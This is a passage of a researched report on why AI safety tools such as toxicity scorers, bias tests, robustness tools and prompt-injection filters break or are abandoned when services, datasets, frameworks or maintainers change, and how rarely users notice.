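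The new plug-in helps separate these explanations because it fixes the speed problem but is still weak against paraphrasing. If many operators install it, or vLLM's developers build it in, then speed was probably the main obstacle. New legal duties to mark AI output could also increase demand, so the comparison would be clearest among operators not subject to those duties. If they still don't use a watermark that slows them by about 1%, then speed was not what held them back.

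## What happens when the service, data format or framework beneath a safety tool changes?

A safety tool can stop working even if nobody changes its code, because it depends on services, data and frameworks that other people control. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will close a widely used toxicity scorer on 31 December 2026. In 2025, Hugging Face stopped supporting a dataset format that at least one well-known bias test had used.

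After such a change, a tool may crash, produce a different number, or keep producing the same number after it has stopped being useful. A different number is usually the most dangerous result, because people can mistake it for a change in the model they are testing.

### The closure of the Perspective API

Jigsaw's Perspective API is a free service that scores how toxic a text is. A program sends a comment to Jigsaw's servers and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

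Publishers have used Perspective API to moderate comments since 2017, and researchers soon adopted it too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to remove toxic text from training data.

Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will run the service until the end of the year, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. It offers no direct help with migration and says only that various tools inspired by Perspective exist. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend replacing their Perspective plugin with one that asks a general language model to judge posts, according to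 the page *Discourse Google Perspective API*.

Several open-source tools call the service:

- HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark suite from Stanford, uses Perspective to score what models write. HELM's *Credentials* page lists a Perspective key among those that users must supply.
- garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, has 22 detectors that send text to Perspective. All are off by default, so the closure affects only people who have chosen to use them.
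- Talk, a comment system from the Coral Project, has a plugin that rejects comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 by default. If Perspective doesn't answer within 300 milliseconds, the plugin skips the check.

If Perspective's servers stop responding, Talk's plugin will fail open and the website will look normal. A benchmark that uses Perspective is more likely to stop with an error because it has no score to report, although this depends on how its developers handle a missing response.

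### Why a new scorer breaks old comparisons

A developer can replace Perspective with another classifier and get the test running again, but the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones, even if both run from 0 to 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, unlike almost any real collection of text. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of readers would find a comment toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters, so a replacement that scores the whole text may flag a long answer for an insult at the end that Perspective would have missed.

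Mixing two scorers can reverse the ranking of two models even when both scorers rank the models in the same order. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of each model's outputs that each scorer flags.

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 4% |
| Model B | 10% | 6% |

A rates as less toxic than B on both scorers. But if a benchmark tested A before the switch and B afterwards, its leaderboard would show 8% for A and 6% for B, so B would look safer.

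Even while Perspective was still running, its scores changed because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, and it didn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. Researchers have a model continue an opening, then score the continuation. The dataset's creators had scored the openings themselves with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023.

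| | Original scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic openings | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic openings | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity | 0.29 | 0.19 |

By these counts, the number of toxic openings fell by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%), although the openings themselves were the same.

In April 2023, the researchers also rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A developer who saw only those two results could easily have concluded that OpenAI had made the model less toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

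Newer research was affected too. For UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, the average toxicity score of the worst continuation fell from 33.2% to 23.6% only months after publication. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large drop.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main replacements, and each has its own drawbacks.

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
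|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Anyone can keep a copy of the model | It covers seven languages, against Perspective's 18, and tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | It is free and covers 13 categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Users can write their own definition of harmful content | The results depend on the wording of that definition, which users may not record |

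Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but its scores differ from Perspective's. Amazon's *Toxicity* page lists it as the default scorer in fmeval, the company's evaluation library. Using Detoxify avoids the problem of a remote service closing or changing, as long as users keep the same version of the model. Amazon warns that the scores may be biased and that the test works only in English.

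Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a link with older research. Researchers can run a new scorer on the same texts and see where the two disagree. The archive contains only scores and record numbers, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, some of which may no longer be available. After the closure, old results based on Perspective will be reproducible at best from stored scores, and nobody will be able to extend them to new models, because Perspective won't be available to score their output.

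The closure is only a partial loss for measurement, because Perspective was flawed. It flagged African-American English disproportionately often. When other researchers compared it with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, its best F1 score was 0.33, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. A better scorer would measure today's models more accurately, but researchers would have to rescore older models before comparing them with newer ones.

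### When a bias test can't load its data

Many bias tests get their data through Hugging Face's datasets library. Some datasets used to come with a loading script, a Python program that fetched and arranged the data. The library ran this script on the user's computer, so a malicious script could do anything the user's own programs could. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face also had to turn off previews of these datasets on its website because some people were abusing them.

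For a time, users could allow a dataset script to run by setting an option called trust_remote_code. Hugging Face removed both the option and support for scripts in version 4.0.0 of the library, released in mid-2025. A program that asks for a script-based dataset now stops with the error "Dataset scripts are no longer supported". In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user reported this error when loading a dataset for finding names in text, and the reply suggested using a converted copy or going back to an older version of the library.

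CrowS-Pairs had the same kind of script. The dataset is used to measure American stereotypes in language models and covers nine types of bias, including race, religion and disability. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CrowS-Pairs* carried a notice that the dataset needed "arbitrary Python code execution" and a request to remove the script. Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's datasets library can't load the dataset in that form.

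Tests based on CrowS-Pairs and on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, are both part of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, according to release notes from EleutherAI, the research group that develops it. The harness is a popular program for running benchmarks. Its maintainers dealt with loading scripts in two ways:

- They moved some tests to copies of the data in Parquet, a table format that contains no program to run. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* shows that in version 0.4.9 they did this for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and for a set of difficult reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard.
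- They told the installer to use only versions of the datasets library below 4.0.0. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, describe this as a temporary measure in version 0.4.9.1, released on 4 August.

The release notes for these versions list no bias or toxicity test that broke. The limit on the library's version applied to the whole harness, so it also protected any bias test that still needed a script. The maintainers had added a group of new bias tests in version 0.4.9, so they were not neglecting this area.

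Converting a dataset is usually easy, but someone has to do it and the owner has to accept the change. In September 2025, a user reported that BIGPATENT, a dataset of patents, no longer loaded. A reply on Hugging Face referred the user to a request asking the dataset's owner to update it. If an owner has lost interest, somebody else can publish a converted copy, but then every test that uses the data has to be pointed to the copy.

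The copy also has to match the original. If it leaves out some sentence pairs from a bias test, the test will run without an error but may give a different score. The harness guards against this by giving each test its own version number. When contributors make a change that breaks comparison with earlier results, they raise the number and record the reason. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this safeguard as a model.

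Removing the scripts improved security, even though it could stop tests that protect people in other ways. The change was probably worthwhile, because somebody only has to convert a dataset once, whereas every script was a risk each time a user ran it. But it was most disruptive for datasets and tests that nobody maintained.

### Changes in frameworks and evaluation suites

Robustness tools are especially exposed to changes in PyTorch and TensorFlow because many of them use the framework's own functions to calculate which small change to a picture or sentence will mislead a model. Owotogbe and colleagues estimated that about half of these tools become inactive within three and a half years. New framework versions keep coming out after the tools become inactive.

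For example, PyTorch switched to restricted loading of model files in version 2.6, which can break older tools. A robustness tool written before that release now stops with an error when it opens certain older kinds of model file, unless the user turns the restriction off. An active project could publish a proper fix, but users of an inactive one have to edit the tool themselves.

Evaluation suites can also stop being actively developed. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says the suite entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, seven months before Perspective's closing date. Volunteers still fix significant bugs when they have time, but they will not add new features or put new results on the leaderboards. They expect the core software to keep working for a long time, but warn that tests relying on outside services may break. The volunteers accept important fixes, so someone could contribute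 a repair for the toxicity test, but the volunteers don't promise to make one themselves.

HELM's old results remain available. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page, also from Stanford, has the responses of 42 models from an earlier HELM leaderboard. A researcher could analyse them again in ten years and get the same answer, but would learn little about the models people were using by then.

They are also hard to compare with results from outside HELM, because HELM generated five continuations for each opening and the original researchers generated 25. One standard measure is the chance that at least one continuation is toxic. If each continuation has an independent 5% chance of being toxic, that measure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five continuations and 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, with 25, so the same model would look about three times as bad under the original method.

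HELM's maintainers suggest that people who need active support consider other evaluation software. Anyone who switches has to check what each test measures as well as its name. For example, an OpenEvals index lists an Arabic version of ToxiGen for LightEval, Hugging Face's evaluation library, among multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice test measures which of several given answers a model prefers, while RealToxicityPrompts measures the text a model generates, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

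### Which result does the most harm?

A crash wastes time, but it doesn't give anyone a false result. Its main danger is that a team with a deadline may delete the broken test instead of repairing it.

A changed score is more dangerous than a test that visibly fails, because the test seems to have worked. If a model's toxicity score falls by a third after Jigsaw retrains its classifier, the company developing the model may credit its own safety work and release it. If the score rises, the company could abandon a method that was working. With a hosted service, even a careful reader may be unable to find the cause, because the program's code and settings haven't changed and the service doesn't report which version of the classifier it used.

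Where threats change quickly, an outdated robustness result can do as much harm as a silent change in a scorer. Readers may notice that a test is outdated from its date and list of attacks, but they have no such clue when a scorer changes silently.

A toxicity classifier that never changes will gradually miss more slurs and coded insults, because people keep inventing new ones. Jigsaw therefore had a good reason to retrain Perspective, but it was a mistake not to give each version a number that users could record and request.

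Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark organisers rescore a fixed set of texts each time they add a model, to detect silent changes in the scorer. If those scores change, the scorer has changed, and the organisers need to rescore all the earlier models. This takes little work, but the organisers need to have kept every model's outputs, and for Perspective it will work only until the end of December.

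### Pinning old versions

Developers can protect a tool from changes in its dependencies by pinning them, which means telling the installer to use only a particular version or range of versions. The harness's limit on the datasets library is one example. A pin is quick to add and gives maintainers time to convert their data before the tests break.

Pinning a tool's version doesn't keep a hosted service running. Someone who installs today's version of HELM in January 2027 will have the same code as now, but Perspective will be gone. Pinning may not keep the data the same either. The CrowS-Pairs loading script, as published on Hugging Face, downloads a file from the main branch of a GitHub repository. If the repository's owners edit the file, a user with a pinned library will get the edited data, and if they delete it, the test will fail.

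Pinning an old version also creates security risks. Users who keep the datasets library below 4.0.0 can still run loading scripts, including malicious ones. They may also miss security fixes, since the pinned versions are now two major versions behind Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), released on 9 November. The risk can be greater with PyTorch. Pinning it below 2.6 to keep an old robustness tool running restores a default that lets a model file run hidden code, and people who test models for weaknesses may well open files from strangers.

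A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so a pin for one old bias test applies to every other program in that environment and can expose them to the same risks. The pin can also limit which models people can test, as Ceppi and Sanchez found with Google's SynthID code.

For script-based datasets, it is safer to use the old version of the library only once. A developer can read the script, run it on an isolated machine with no passwords or private files, and save the data as Parquet. After checking that the copy matches the original, the developer can run the test with the current library. A robustness tool that depends on an old framework every time it runs needs its own isolated environment instead, and its users should open only model files they trust.

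A test result is easier to interpret if it comes with a record of the software used to produce it, whether or not the software version was pinned. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a robustness tool's exact version, its maintenance status, the frameworks it supports and the other packages installed with it. For a hosted scorer, Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording the date of the request, the threshold and, if the service gives one, the version. If two scores differ, these records can at least show whether anything besides the model changed.

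## Why do maintainers let safety features go?

Safety features need work from their maintainers every year, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A maintainer who is short of time can drop one and lose very little, even if everyone else loses a lot. Volunteers, university researchers and companies face this problem in different ways. Sometimes dropping the feature is the right decision, because it no longer works well enough to be worth the effort.

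### Why open-source projects stop

Nobody appears to have surveyed the maintainers of safety tools about why they stopped, but Coelho and Valente published a detailed survey of ordinary projects, *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017). They started with the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub and looked for those that had gone a year without a commit or whose documentation called them unmaintained. They asked the developers why they had stopped, and took further explanations from the documentation. After excluding projects that developers considered finished or planned to revive, they had 104 failed projects.

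| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| A stronger competitor appeared | 27 |
| The project was no longer useful | 20 |
| The main developer lacked time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| The project relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| The developers fell out | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| A company acquired the project | 1 |

The counts add up to 110 because some projects had more than one reason. Competitors, lost usefulness and outdated technology account for 61 of the 110. In many of those cases users had something better to move to, so the end of a project was not always bad for them.

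Another 36 of the reasons concern one person's time or interest. One developer had started a project during a long vacation and found that it needed five or six hours of work a day. Another stopped after being fired by the company that owned the project. Of the 118 developers who answered by email, 82 had received no funding.

Few owners managed to hand their projects over. In five cases volunteers offered to become core developers, and the owners either didn't reply or didn't accept. Two projects got new maintainers, who then made only minor changes. But new people can rescue a project if the owner accepts them. Coelho and Valente also looked at 35 projects that had almost stopped and then recovered, and 14 of them had attracted new core developers.

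Max Woolf, a data scientist who blogs as minimaxir, wrote in 2023 about maintaining AI software without pay. He had given simpleaichat, his library for using ChatGPT, few dependencies so that it would keep working while he took a break. When he came back, users were asking whether he had abandoned it, although nothing was broken. He has stopped publishing small projects and AI models because he expects people to demand repairs years later, whenever a dependency breaks. This is only one maintainer's experience, but it suggests that demands for support can keep some software from being released.

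Exhausted maintainers sometimes stay with a project. Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, which draws on experience rather than survey data, describes a "burnout plateau" in which the maintainer still accepts spelling corrections and routine updates but puts off anything that needs a design decision. This would be especially bad for a content filter, because changing what it blocks is a design decision, and the repository would still look active while those changes were put off.

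### When is a feature worth keeping?

In an active library the maintainers are still there, and they have to choose which features to keep. A simple rule describes the choice. Let *C* be the yearly cost of testing a feature, fixing it and answering questions about it. Let *M* be what the maintainer gets from the feature, such as income, reputation or use in their own work. The maintainer keeps the feature while:

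*M* > *C*

Let *E* be its value to everyone else. Society as a whole is better off keeping the feature while:

*M* + *E* > *C*

The two rules give different results when the cost is higher than the maintainer's own benefit but lower than the total benefit. The table uses invented numbers.

| Feature | Yearly cost (*C*) | Value to maintainer (*M*) | Value to everyone else (*E*) | Maintainer's choice | Best for society |
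|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular image pipeline | $4,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 | Keep | Keep |
| Watermark | $3,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | Drop | Keep |
| Outdated filter | $3,000 | $500 | $1,000 | Drop | Drop |

The maintainer saves $2,000 a year by dropping the watermark, and society loses $18,000. A grant of slightly more than $2,000 a year would change the decision. The outdated filter, by contrast, isn't worth its cost to anyone. An outsider reading the revision history couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both the maintainer deleted something that cost more than it brought in.

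Maintainers don't calculate these sums, and the value to everyone else is very hard to measure. But they can observe demand from their own users, as vLLM's developers do, which reflects *M* fairly well but leaves out most of *E*.

Safety features may do even worse in practice, because the rule assumes that the maintainer has time for everything worth doing. If the maintainer can afford only $4,000 worth of work a year, the image pipeline would still be a better use of that time than the watermark, even if the watermark brought in $3,500 and so passed the test.

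### Complaints about false alarms

Users can see when a filter blocks something harmless, but they rarely know when it has protected them. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 pictures, of which 500 are harmful. It catches 400 of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless pictures, or 995. If one in fifty of those false alarms leads to a complaint, the maintainer receives about 20. The maintainer probably hears nothing about the 400 harmful pictures the filter caught, and can stop the complaints by deleting it.

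Some of the cases fit this pattern. Users of Stable Diffusion XL complained about red dots that they blamed on its watermark, while people protected from fake pictures by a watermark have no reason to write to Hugging Face. But the user who started the forum thread about the missing safety checker wanted it back. Developers responsible for what their applications show have good reason to ask for such a filter.

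Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that filters that check a language model's replies generally raise few false alarms. It attributed much of this to the models themselves, which seldom produce anything objectionable in reply to a harmless prompt. Complaints about false alarms are probably a bigger problem for image filters such as the Stable Diffusion checker, which blocked images of dolphins.

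The claim is plausible but rests on individual cases. To test it, someone would have to collect the issues users file about several filters and count separately those that report false alarms, report missed harms or request more protection.

### People who never file an issue

Many of the people a safety feature protects never use the library. Deepfake software, which puts one person's face on another person in a video, is an extreme example. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study that classified 96% of online deepfakes as nonconsensual pornography. Nearly all of it showed famous women, who are unlikely to use the software or report bugs in it.

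The researchers interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source deepfake project, among them developers, moderators and users. The project's leaders had discussed a filter to block pornographic pictures and a watermark to identify deepfakes, but decided against such restrictions. People in the project gave several reasons:

- Anyone can change open-source code, so someone would soon take the restriction out.
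- Users would move to a fork without the filter, where they would also escape the project's ethical rules and moderators.
- Forcing restrictions on users would mean invading their computers.
- Other deepfake software exists, so the misuse would continue anyway.

One participant thought a filter would stop many people who want to make abusive pornography, even if skilled programmers could remove it, because those people care about the result and not about how the software works. This seems right until someone publishes a fork without the filter, because then avoiding it takes no skill. The effect of a removable filter therefore depends on how easily people can find such a fork.

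The interviews also show how developers can hear about users' problems without hearing about victims' problems. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with his software. He said someone could argue that he should ban them, but he overlooked what they were doing because the reports helped him fix bugs.

Outsiders did have some influence. After news coverage linked the project to pornography, Google dropped it from search results and GitHub put it behind a login page. The leaders published a statement on acceptable uses, adopted a code of conduct, and refuse technical help to anyone who wants to make pornographic deepfakes. Damage to a project's reputation can give its maintainers a reason to care about third parties, but here the leaders responded with community rules rather than a filter. Rules take less work to maintain than a filter, but users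 can ignore them as long as they don't ask for help.

Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so developers elsewhere may care less about misuse. The project's leaders were deciding whether to add a safety feature, and removing an existing one might meet more resistance.

### When researchers publish and move on

University researchers get most of the reward for a tool when they publish the paper about it, but the tool still needs maintenance afterward. Nesbitt calls software a "thesis orphan" when its author graduates and leaves. The laboratory may still own the repository, but a colleague who takes it over earns no citations for the work.

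How quickly authors leave seems to depend on the kind of software. *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019) found that GitHub repositories cited in computer science papers had a median lifespan of five years, compared with 15 days in computational science, where researchers use programs to study other subjects. The study suggests that these scientists often publish their code only when the paper comes out. They may have worked on it privately for years, so the 15 days are a poor measure of how long the whole project lasted.

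Safety tools look much more like the computer science repositories, judging by the median of about three and a half years that Owotogbe and colleagues estimated for robustness tools. Authors evidently keep maintaining their tools after publication, but many have stopped by the time a doctoral student would have graduated.

The figures for fairness tools also fit the claim. Mim and colleagues traced 43% of the tools to companies, 40% to universities and 17% to individuals. Most of those from universities and individuals had few, irregular pull requests, while Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox merged 637 in 2022 alone. Exceptions included the academic tool Synthcity, where contributions had recently jumped. A research group that keeps using a tool for new papers has a reason to maintain it.

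These comparisons don't separate the effect of losing an author from the effect of having fewer staff to begin with. A better test would compare a tool's activity before and after its main author changed jobs.

### What happened to Protect AI's free tools

Companies can pay people to maintain a tool, but company priorities change. The security company Protect AI published three free tools that had different outcomes around the time Palo Alto Networks bought the company. Rebuff detected prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. LLM Guard checked prompts and replies for prompt injection, personal data, toxic language and other problems. ModelScan looks for unsafe code in model files.

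Rebuff was in decline well before the sale. According to Cankurt's *Rebuff*, the tool's last release came out in January 2024, and Protect AI had moved its work on prompt injection to LLM Guard. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 7 August 2024, almost nine months before Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced the deal on 28 April 2025. Protect AI archived Rebuff 18 days later, on 16 May. The sale may have prompted the company to tidy up its repositories, but it doesn't explain why work on Rebuff had already stopped.

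Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, which maintained LLM Guard, is a better explanation for that tool's decline. According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, the last release was in May 2025, after the deal was announced and before it closed that July. In October, Palo Alto Networks said it had finished integrating Protect AI into its commercial security platform, Prisma AIRS. Ben writes in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that development slowed after the acquisition and that the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. He works for Grepture, which sells a replacement. Protect AI has also stopped maintaining the classifiers that LLM Guard uses.

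Palo Alto Networks plausibly had a business reason not to continue LLM Guard. When it completed its purchase of Protect AI, it said that Protect AI's technology and staff would be a "cornerstone" of Prisma AIRS, and it didn't mention the free tools. Prisma AIRS protects AI applications while they run, as LLM Guard did. Continuing LLM Guard would have meant paying staff to improve a free alternative to the company's own product.

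ModelScan survived the sale. Protect AI's *ModelScan* page still offered it as free and open source afterwards, and a copy of the company's GitHub page shows an update in February 2026. Cankurt notes in *Protect AI Guardian* that Guardian, the company's commercial scanner, is built on ModelScan. The owner therefore benefits from keeping ModelScan working.

The Protect AI case suggests that what happens to a free tool after an acquisition depends on whether the new owner's products use it or compete with it. The case covers only three tools from one company, so it can't show how often acquisitions end safety tools. In Coelho and Valente's survey, acquisition explained only one of the 104 failures, but individuals owned most of the projects they considered, and companies probably buy those less often.

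Someone outside the company has published a maintained fork of LLM Guard on PyPI, but users may not find it. Coelho and Valente looked up the most popular fork of each failed project and found that three-quarters of those forks had 13 stars or fewer. The usual command still installs the original LLM Guard.

### AI-generated contributions

AI tools have made it much easier to write a bug report or propose a code change, but someone still has to check each one. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) gives figures from two well-known projects. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, counted two submissions of what he calls "AI slop" in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025. Keeley Hammond, who helps maintain Electron, a framework for desktop applications, said that it received twice as many proposals in 2025, many of them AI-generated noise.

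Thirty-seven submissions a year is less than one a week, so the burden on curl depends on how long each takes to check. A team could probably handle that, but one volunteer might have to give up other work. The counts end in 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since then. More of the reports may now be correct, but correct reports also take time to check, and then someone has to fix the bugs.

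AI may also reduce what maintainers get in return for their work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 preprint by Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann, presents an economic model of this effect, according to LeadDev. Traditionally, developers who install a library also read its documentation, ask questions and sometimes contribute fixes, which brings the maintainer a reputation, consulting work and sales. An AI agent can choose and install the library without doing any of this. The preprint's example is Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing websites. Its creator said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue by almost 80%. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so AI may not be the only cause.

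If both effects are real, *C* is rising and *M* is falling. Maintainers would first let go of features that were barely worth maintaining before, which probably include many safety features. But no one seems to have traced the loss of a particular safety feature to AI-generated contributions, and AI agents that do maintenance could bring *C* back down.

### When removal is justified

A weak filter can do harm by making people feel safe. A website operator may see that a filter is on and not install a better one. Ben raises a similar concern about LLM Guard. Its scanner for leaked passwords and access keys won't recognise new kinds of key, and people keep inventing new forms of prompt injection. He thinks archiving the repository is more honest than letting it decay without telling users. A filter may also add little to what the model already does. Unit 42 warns that output filters may not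 reliably catch harmful content that a model's own training fails to stop.

Removal isn't automatically an improvement, because some website owners would replace the filter with nothing. Let *f* be the share of harmful content that the old filter catches, and *b* the share that a better filter catches. Let *r* be the share of owners who would install the better filter if the old one disappeared, and assume that none of them switch while it is there. If every website gets the same amount of harmful content, keeping the old filter stops more of it when:

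*f* > *r* × *b*

Suppose the better filter catches 80% of what it should and the old one catches 50%. Removing the old one then helps only if more than 62.5% of owners install the better one. If the old filter catches only 10%, removal helps once more than 12.5% do. The argument that a weak filter gives false confidence is therefore convincing when the filter has almost stopped working, but much less so when it is mediocre. Maintainers could instead keep a mediocre filter and publish its failure rate, though that wouldn't save them any work.

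The other good reason to remove a safety feature is that it saves maintainers time. A team that spends 30 hours a year on an outdated filter could use those hours to test a better one. The saved time justifies the removal only if the team does test a better filter, or if the old one was worth less than whatever the team did instead.

Outsiders can look for several kinds of evidence that maintainers removed a feature for good reasons:

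- Recent tests show how much harm it caught and how often it raised false alarms.
- A replacement covers the same harm for the same users.
- The maintainers announced the decision before they stopped fixing the feature.
- They have since put work into better protection.

Protect AI's decision to drop Rebuff looks partly sensible, because it was working on a broader replacement, LLM Guard. But it archived Rebuff nine months after the last change to the code, and anyone who then moved to LLM Guard had to move again 14 months later.

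LLM Guard was also archived about 14 months after its last release. The copy of Protect AI's GitHub page shows that the repository was updated in December 2025, so somebody was still doing some work on it, but users who installed the package from PyPI got no new version. A notice in mid-2025 would have given them an extra year to find a replacement.

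## Do users notice the loss, and what harm has followed?

In a large study of JavaScript packages, only 18% of the projects that depended on an abandoned package removed it, and those that did took more than a year on average. Users of a safety feature may be even slower to notice its loss, because an application usually runs just as well without its safety filter. For the same reason, harm is hard to trace. There is good evidence that some losses have reduced protection, but much less evidence that they have increased harmful output or hurt anyone.

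### How developers find out

Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had dealt with abandoned dependencies. They recruited the developers through projects that used packages from npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) or Composer (PHP). They sent 412 invitations, so those who accepted may care more about the subject than most developers do.

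Many of the developers noticed the abandonment when they looked at the package's repository and saw few commits, unanswered bug reports or a notice from the maintainers. Often they looked only because they had traced an error to the package or wanted to consult its code. Others saw an automatic warning. Since 2015, Composer has let maintainers flag a package as abandoned, and npm has had a similar flag since 2020, but in 2023 the researchers could not find an equivalent on PyPI.

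All of these checks can miss a broken safety feature. A filter that passes every picture produces no error to trace. If the filter is part of a busy library such as Diffusers, a developer who checks the repository will see many recent commits.

The developers worried most about packages that run in the finished product or handle security, and less about those they used only for development and testing. Bias and robustness tests usually belong to the second group, so developers may give them the least attention.

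None of the developers had experienced a security vulnerability from an abandoned dependency, and several said the abandonment had made no real difference. The problems they described were mostly technical, such as a core library that would not work when one team moved from Python 2 to Python 3. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary software, but the developers were describing effects on their own projects, and the people harmed when a filter or watermark fails are often outside the project.

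### How many projects respond

Two years later, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues measured how projects respond when a dependency is abandoned, in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*. They examined 28,100 npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had announced it, or if two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. By this rule, maintainers abandoned 4,108 packages (15%) during those six years. The true share is probably higher, because the rule misses packages that faded slowly.

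The researchers estimated that about 78,000 projects on GitHub depended directly on one of these packages when it was abandoned and were still active afterward. That is about 19 per package, few enough for a departing maintainer to contact, but maintainers have no reliable way to find them. The estimate excludes projects that depended on an abandoned package indirectly, through another package.

The researchers identified 2,288 active projects that had been exposed, drawn from a random sample, and followed them until September 2023. For comparison, they measured how often projects installed ordinary updates and fixes for known vulnerabilities.

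| What happened to the dependency | Projects followed | Share that responded | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its maintainers abandoned it | 2,288 | 18% removed it | 13.5 months |
| Its maintainers released an ordinary update | 7,916 | 17% installed it | 10.5 months |
| Its maintainers fixed a known vulnerability | 3,857 | 45% installed the fix | 8.5 months |

The averages cover only projects that responded. The last two rows also leave out projects that install new versions automatically, so the real response rate for vulnerabilities is much higher than 45%. Projects have no comparable automatic response to abandonment.

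The difference between the first and last rows matters for safety features. Keras's developers released their fix for the safe_mode fault with a vulnerability identifier, which security software can match against installed packages. NVIDIA gave no identifier to its fixes for NeMo Guardrails checks that wrongly reported a pass, so users were probably less likely to hear about them.

An explicit notice of abandonment helped. At any given time, a project that still had the package was 1.58 times as likely to remove it if the maintainers had posted a notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This figure is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups act. If *S* is the share of projects that would still have the package after some period without a notice, the share with a notice is:

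*S*^1.58

Suppose that, without a notice, 15% of projects would remove a package within two years, so the share still using it (*S*) is 0.85. With a notice, that share would be 0.85^1.58, or about 0.77, so 23% would have removed it. A notice therefore speeds up removal considerably, but most projects would still be using the package after two years.

Part of this effect may come from how the researchers measured time. If a package stopped getting commits without a notice, they started counting at the last commit, when nobody could yet know it was the last. If a package had a notice, they started counting when the notice appeared. For example, Palo Alto Networks archived LLM Guard about 14 months after the tool's last release, so by this method its users would have had more than a year of warning signs before the counting started.

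The study also counts any removal of a package as a response, whether the developer replaced it, copied its code or gave up what it did. Losing date formatting is rarely serious, but a project that gives up content filtering loses that protection altogether and would still count as having responded to the decay.

### What carries over to Python AI libraries

The interview study included Python packages, so its account of how developers notice abandonment probably applies to AI libraries. A clear notice should also help users of those libraries, because Python developers can't respond to a problem until they know about it. The exact percentages are less likely to apply.

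One reason is that npm packages have many more dependencies than PyPI packages. According to *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019), a fifth of npm packages had more than 100 direct and indirect dependencies, while a fifth of PyPI packages had more than 10. Python developers may therefore find it easier to keep track of theirs. The same study found no sign in either registry that popular packages were less likely to be abandoned, which fits the finding that GitHub stars are a poor guide to whether a robustness tool is maintained.

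The npm study also followed whole packages, so its results are more relevant to someone using LLM Guard than to someone using one filter inside Diffusers. An average across packages can't describe both deleted features and silent failures. Developers usually notice a deleted feature at once, because their programs stop with an error, but they may never notice one that remains in the code but silently does nothing.

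The figures may also be out of date. AI coding agents can now do much of the work of replacing a package, so developers who know about a problem may act sooner. But someone still has to discover that a filter has stopped working or ask an agent to check.

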